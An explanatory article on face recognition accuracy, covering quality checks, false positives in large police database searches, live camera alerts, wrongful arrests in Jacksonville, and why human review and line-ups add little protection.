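A strict quality check can improve a system's reported accuracy while making the system worse for its users. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 genuine customers try to open an account in poor light.

| | Loose quality check | Strict quality check |
|---|---|---|
| Photos that pass the quality check | 900 | 400 |
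| Photos that then match | 765 | 392 |
| FNMR among the photos compared | 15% | 2% |
| Customers turned away in total | 235 | 608 |

The strict check lowers the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 15% to 2% but turns away more than twice as many people. Face detectors that reject difficult photos distort accuracy figures in the same way. Retaking the photo helps someone who blinked, but not someone with a cheap camera and dim lighting. Fixed brightness limits may also reject people with some skin tones more often than others, which Busch lists as a subject of current research.

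A loose quality check sends more photos taken outside the intended capture conditions to the recognition network, which can cause false matches. The risk is greater in remote account opening than at a border gate, because the photo of the document may be poor too. The recognisability score that Deng and colleagues used to set aside blurred faces addresses this problem.

Quality checks do little to stop a careful impostor, who can choose a sharp, frontal, well-lit photo of the victim. Such a photo may pass more easily than a genuine customer's selfie taken in dim light. A strict check may still help the liveness software, because blur and heavy compression can hide the fine texture that reveals a print or a screen.

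Retakes also give an attacker more chances. Suppose a liveness check misses 7% of one kind of fake, and the recognition network matches 90% of those with the victim. A single attempt then succeeds 6.3% of the time. If attempts were independent, about 18% of attackers would succeed within three tries and 48% within ten. In practice, the same fake will often fail again for the same reason, but an attacker can change it between tries. A limit on attempts reduces this risk but locks out genuine customers who need several tries to get a usable photo.

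Multiplying error rates in this way also assumes that the checks fail independently. If one fake can defeat two checks for related reasons, testing each check separately will make the system look safer than it is. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) reported in *Ghost Attack* that a single physical method could defeat recognition and liveness checks together. Their laboratory tests used open-source models and faces on a screen instead of live people. An operator therefore needs to run attacks through the complete system and count how many both pass as live and match the victim.

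## Searching large databases in police work

A border gate compares a traveller with one passport photo, but a police search for an unknown suspect may compare one image with tens of millions of photos. Each comparison is another chance to match the wrong person. Whether a wrong match harms anyone depends on what officers do with it.

### How false matches grow with the gallery

Suppose the person in the probe image is not in the gallery. Each comparison with a stranger stays below the threshold with a probability of 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, all N of them stay below it with a probability of (1 − FMR)ᴺ. In every other case the search returns at least one false candidate, so:

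FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

With an FMR of one in a million and a gallery of one million people, the FPIR is 1 − 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. A threshold strict enough for a border gate would therefore produce a false candidate in most searches for people who are not in the gallery. The last column of the table shows how strict the threshold must be to keep the FPIR at 1%.

| People in the gallery | FPIR at an FMR of 1 in a million | FMR needed for an FPIR of 1% |
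|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 19 million | over 99.99% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

The set of photos in the last row is about as large as the custody photo collection in Britain's Police National Database, which officers search around 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its software.

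Real searches depart from the formula because comparisons that share a probe are not independent. Some probes resemble far more people in the gallery than others do. Suppose nine probes in ten have an FMR of one in 10 million, and the tenth, perhaps a blurred one, has an FMR of 9.1 in a million, so that the average is still one in a million. In a gallery of a million, each of the nine good probes has a 9.5% chance of producing a false candidate, and the bad one is almost certain to produce one. The overall FPIR is then about 19%, instead of the 63% the formula gives, but this average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular search.

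A false match is also more likely when the gallery is full of people of the same sex, age and origin as the person in the probe photo. Grother notes that in a gallery of 12 million mugshots, twins, siblings and people filed under two names add further high scores. Several photos of the same look-alike add less risk than the same number of photos of different people.

### Searches that always return somebody

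The formula applies only if the system uses a threshold. In investigation mode, the system always returns a list of candidates, and if the suspect is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is innocent of the crime.

The Home Office reports that the British software returned the right person in over 99% of test searches when that person was in the gallery. Suppose police run 1,000 searches without a threshold, and half of the suspects are in the gallery. About 495 lists would include the suspect, and the other 505 would contain only innocent people. The investigator can't tell from the list alone which kind it is. A larger gallery is more likely to include the suspect, but when the suspect is missing, the closest look-alike is also more convincing.

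A threshold can leave some of those lists empty, but it can also remove genuine leads. In 2024, Britain's police chiefs raised the threshold after tests found that the software returned more false positives for some demographic groups. Both false positives and successful matches fell. Later in November they lowered it again after complaints from the police forces using it, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

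### Live cameras

Police search a database with a crime-scene image to identify an unknown person, whereas they use live cameras to detect when someone on a watchlist of names and photos walks past. The watchlist is usually far smaller than a national database, and the software raises an alert only when a similarity score reaches the threshold. Officers then meet the person and can check their identity before doing anything else.

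Police forces usually publish false alerts as a share of all faces scanned. The table also gives them as a share of all alerts. The London figures combine data from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, and the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). The others come from the Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* and Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

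| Police force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | about 1 in 300,000 | 0.5% |
| Western Australia, June to October 2026 | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | about 1 in 153,000 | 3.1% |
| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | about 1 in 500,000 | 100% |

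British Transport Police had the lowest rate of false alerts per face, but its only alert was wrong. One alert is too few to estimate how often its alerts are wrong, but the contrast shows that the two rates measure different things. The rate per face matters to a passer-by, who could be wrongly flagged, while an officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong.

The share of alerts that are false depends on how many wanted people walk past the camera. Suppose a camera makes one false alert per 300,000 faces and recognises everyone on the watchlist. If 200 wanted people are among 300,000 passers-by, one alert in 201 is false. If only one wanted person is among them, one alert in two is false, with the same software and threshold. Neither the false alert rate per face nor the share of alerts that are false includes wanted people whom cameras miss.

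A rate of one false alert per 300,000 faces requires a very strict threshold. If the watchlist held 10,000 people, the formula would give a false match rate (FMR) of about one in three billion.

In London, the consequences of false alerts were mild. According to the Metropolitan Police, officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups, and a comparison would also require knowing the racial makeup of the people who walked past the cameras.

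### Two arrests in Florida

A false lead from a crime-scene search can do much more harm, because officers may apply for an arrest warrant without having met the person. Two cases from the Jacksonville area show how this happens.

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a young child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran grainy surveillance photos of the suspect through face recognition software, which returned Robert Dillon as a possible match. Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a line-up. This account comes from *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) by the American Civil Liberties Union, which represents Dillon. But Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports that two witnesses identified him.

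The police also had evidence that pointed away from Dillon. A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a "regular", but Dillon lived five hours away and told police he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of number-plate cameras found no sign of his car near the restaurant in the days around the crime. The ACLU alleges that police left all this out of their warrant application. Officers arrested him in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail. He borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to pay bail. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and in June 2026 he sued the Jacksonville Beach police and two sheriff's offices.

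Jalil Richardson spent much longer in jail. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville bought a car from a stranger in a supermarket car park and then learned it was stolen. Investigators ran surveillance footage of the seller through face recognition software, which returned Richardson with a score of 85%. The buyer and his brother, who had also been at the sale, both picked Richardson out of a photo line-up. The sheriff's office told Action News Jax that both men had spent about 30 minutes with the seller.

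But Richardson lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, about 400 miles away, and his timesheets showed he was at work there at the time of the sale. Police held him for 33 days in North Carolina and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. Prosecutors dropped the case after his lawyer supplied the timesheets. Richardson says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

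The State Attorney's Office said that the 85% score and the two identifications had been enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The sheriff's office called the score a "probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photos are, but a score of 85% does not mean an 85% chance that the photos show the same person. Suppose one stranger in 10 million would score as high as Richardson did. In a gallery of 40 million people, about four strangers would reach that score by chance. If the offender is also in the gallery and scores as high, each of the five has about a one in five chance of being the offender. If the offender is not in the gallery, everyone who reaches that score is innocent.

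### What is known about the images

There is some evidence that a poor image may have contributed to Dillon's arrest. In WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026), his lawyer described the searched image as a still from a low-resolution camera, taken at an angle, with the face in shadow. In an earlier case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a search with a grainy photo of a hooded, partly covered face, and he was held for 17 months. The Federation of American Scientists says that nobody could expect a reliable identification from such a photo.

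No comparable information about the footage in Richardson's case is public. The sheriff's office said only that image quality and the angle of the face can alter scores, which is true of any search.

When a search with a poor image produces a false match, the image quality may not be the cause. A sharp photo also produces a look-alike if the person is missing from the gallery. To tell which caused the error, an investigator would need to know whether the offender was in the gallery and repeat the search with a better image of the same person. The public accounts of the Florida cases report no such test.

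### How many wrongful arrests

As of June 10, 2026, the ACLU had counted 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on an incorrect face recognition result. The count includes only publicly known cases, so the true number is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

The figure of 15 has the clearest source, but other counts from the same year differ. The Federation of American Scientists gave "at least nine" as of March. The ACLU's own count was 14 in April, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) cited Dillon's lawyers for a count of more than two dozen since 2019, which contradicts the ACLU's announcement of the lawsuit two days earlier.

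These counts do not give an error rate, which would require the number of searches, the number of arrests that followed and the outcome of each. British figures are also incomplete. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites two cases: Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer whose case went to court. The official police inspectorate could not establish whether demographic bias in the software had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

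### Human review of the candidates

Police forces usually rely on a trained person to reject the wrong candidates. This is harder than comparing two randomly chosen photos, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person in the probe image.

David White and colleagues measured how well people check the matches suggested by face recognition software in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015). Participants viewed lists of candidates that a passport office's software had selected from a large database, and decided whether the person in the probe photo was on the list. Students were wrong more than half the time with adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better, so practice alone had not helped. Specialist examiners with extensive training were about 20 percentage points more accurate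 but still made many mistakes.

The photos were passport portraits, and surveillance stills are generally lower in quality. But participants could not check an address or an alibi, as a detective can.

Reviewers may also defer to the software. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to judge pairs of faces, some labelled with an earlier decision that they showed the same person or different people. The labels didn't affect how well the volunteers could tell faces apart, but they shifted answers towards the earlier decision, whether the volunteers thought it came from a computer or a person. A police reviewer who sees a candidate at rank 1 with a score of 85% receives a similar hint.

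A second reviewer adds little protection if both reviewers see the same two photos and the same score. The Federation of American Scientists says that software is often more accurate than people and tends to make errors on hard cases, which people may be unable to correct.

### Why a line-up adds so little

In both Florida cases, witnesses appeared to confirm the software's choice. The ACLU argues in Dillon's lawsuit that such identifications are tainted from the start. The software returns a suspect because he resembles the offender, and police then put his photo in a lineup with "fillers", people known to be innocent who resemble the suspect. He may well look more like the offender than any of the fillers do, because police did not choose them by comparing them with the offender's image.

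Suppose, for illustration, that witnesses pick the offender 80% of the time when his photo is one of six. An innocent suspect whom police found through a number plate would resemble the offender only by chance, so a witness who guesses would pick him about one time in six. An identification is then 4.8 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent. But an innocent suspect whom police found through a face search would probably look like the offender, and witnesses might pick him 70% of the time. An identification is then only 1.14 times as likely if the suspect is guilty as if he is innocent.

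A second witness does not solve the problem, because the resemblance that misleads one witness also misleads the other. Two identifications of the suspect found through the number plate would together be about 23 times as likely if he were guilty as if he were innocent. For the look-alike, they would be only 1.3 times as likely. In Richardson's case, the buyer and his brother had both seen the seller at length, and both chose the wrong man.

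The 70% figure is an assumption, and the real one would vary with the witness, the fillers and the look-alike. The ACLU's argument follows directly from how the search works, though it comes from lawyers trying to win a case. Police could learn more from a line-up if they first had independent evidence against the suspect, or if they chose fillers who resembled the offender as closely as the suspect did.

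### A lead or a reason to arrest

Police officially treat a search result as a lead. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs Florida's statewide system, which uses algorithms from Idemia and holds about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photos. The office says that results are never "matches" and that every one requires independent investigation, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*. It calls failures to investigate "a people problem". The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, said of Dillon's case that if anyone offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denies that the software was the deciding factor in Richardson's arrest and points to the two witnesses.

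This defence is right that no software made the arrests. But the line-ups were not separate evidence, because the search had determined whose photo the witnesses saw.

Critics disagree about the remedy. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says the technology is too dangerous for police to use at all. Big Brother Watch accepts that searches of stored photos may have a place if the law limits them as it limits the use of DNA and fingerprints. The ACLU wants Florida's police to adopt safeguards.

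In Britain, the Home Office says that face recognition results are intelligence, not evidence, and that investigators must always seek corroboration. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported that they did not always do so. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about this. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two thirds could not recall any face recognition training in the past year.

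According to HMICFRS's summary, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, less experienced investigators did not always understand the need to corroborate a match. Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which overreliance had led to inappropriate action, but supervision was too inconsistent to catch such cases reliably. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records. Only two forces audited the correct number, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none at all, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*.

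Detroit adopted a stricter rule in 2024 when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020 after a face search. According to Eurasia Review, the settlement bars police from building a line-up on a face recognition lead alone, and from seeking an arrest warrant based only on the lead and the resulting identification. Detectives need independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor has to review it. Going by the public accounts, that rule would have blocked the warrants for both Dillon and Richardson unless police had found other evidence.

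The rule also suggests a test that anyone can apply to a case file by removing the name the software suggested, and everything that followed from it, and seeing what still connects the suspect to the crime. In Richardson's case, a call to his employer might have settled the matter before the arrest.

In Western Australia, an alert from a live camera does not by itself give officers grounds to arrest anyone or use their powers. The European Union's AI Act restricts live use by police in public places to specified exceptions, and forbids decisions that legally harm someone if they are based only on the system's output. It has no general ban on searching stored photos. The British government plans a specific law and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

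### When the photo itself is a lie

*How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) brought to light a third Jacksonville case in September. Unlike Dillon's, it began with a deliberate deception. A sex offender was using a dating app to contact an undercover officer he believed to be a 13-year-old girl. He sent two photos he had taken from the Facebook page of a 38-year-old supermarket manager.

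Police ran the photos through the statewide system and arrested the manager. After he posted bail, a court ordered him to live apart from his children, including a baby. The case cost him $45,000.

In this case the software apparently matched the face correctly, because the man it found was the man in the photos. The police wrongly assumed that he had also sent them, and needed evidence about who controlled the account. A more accurate algorithm would have been even more likely to identify him, and a human reviewer would rightly have agreed that the faces matched. A liveness check has no role when police search with a photo from a chat.

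Richardson's case may involve something similar. Biometric Update notes that the seller of the stolen car used a fake Georgia identity card, and that local reporting did not make clear whether the card showed Richardson's face.

More technical attacks could misdirect a search in the same way. Someone could send police a generated face that the software matches to a chosen victim but that looks like a different person to a human reviewer. An evasion attack could also harm a bystander, because if the system always fills its candidate list and a disguise keeps the offender off it, the list contains only other people. None of the wrongful arrests described here involved such an attack, and stealing a photo is far easier than carrying one out.
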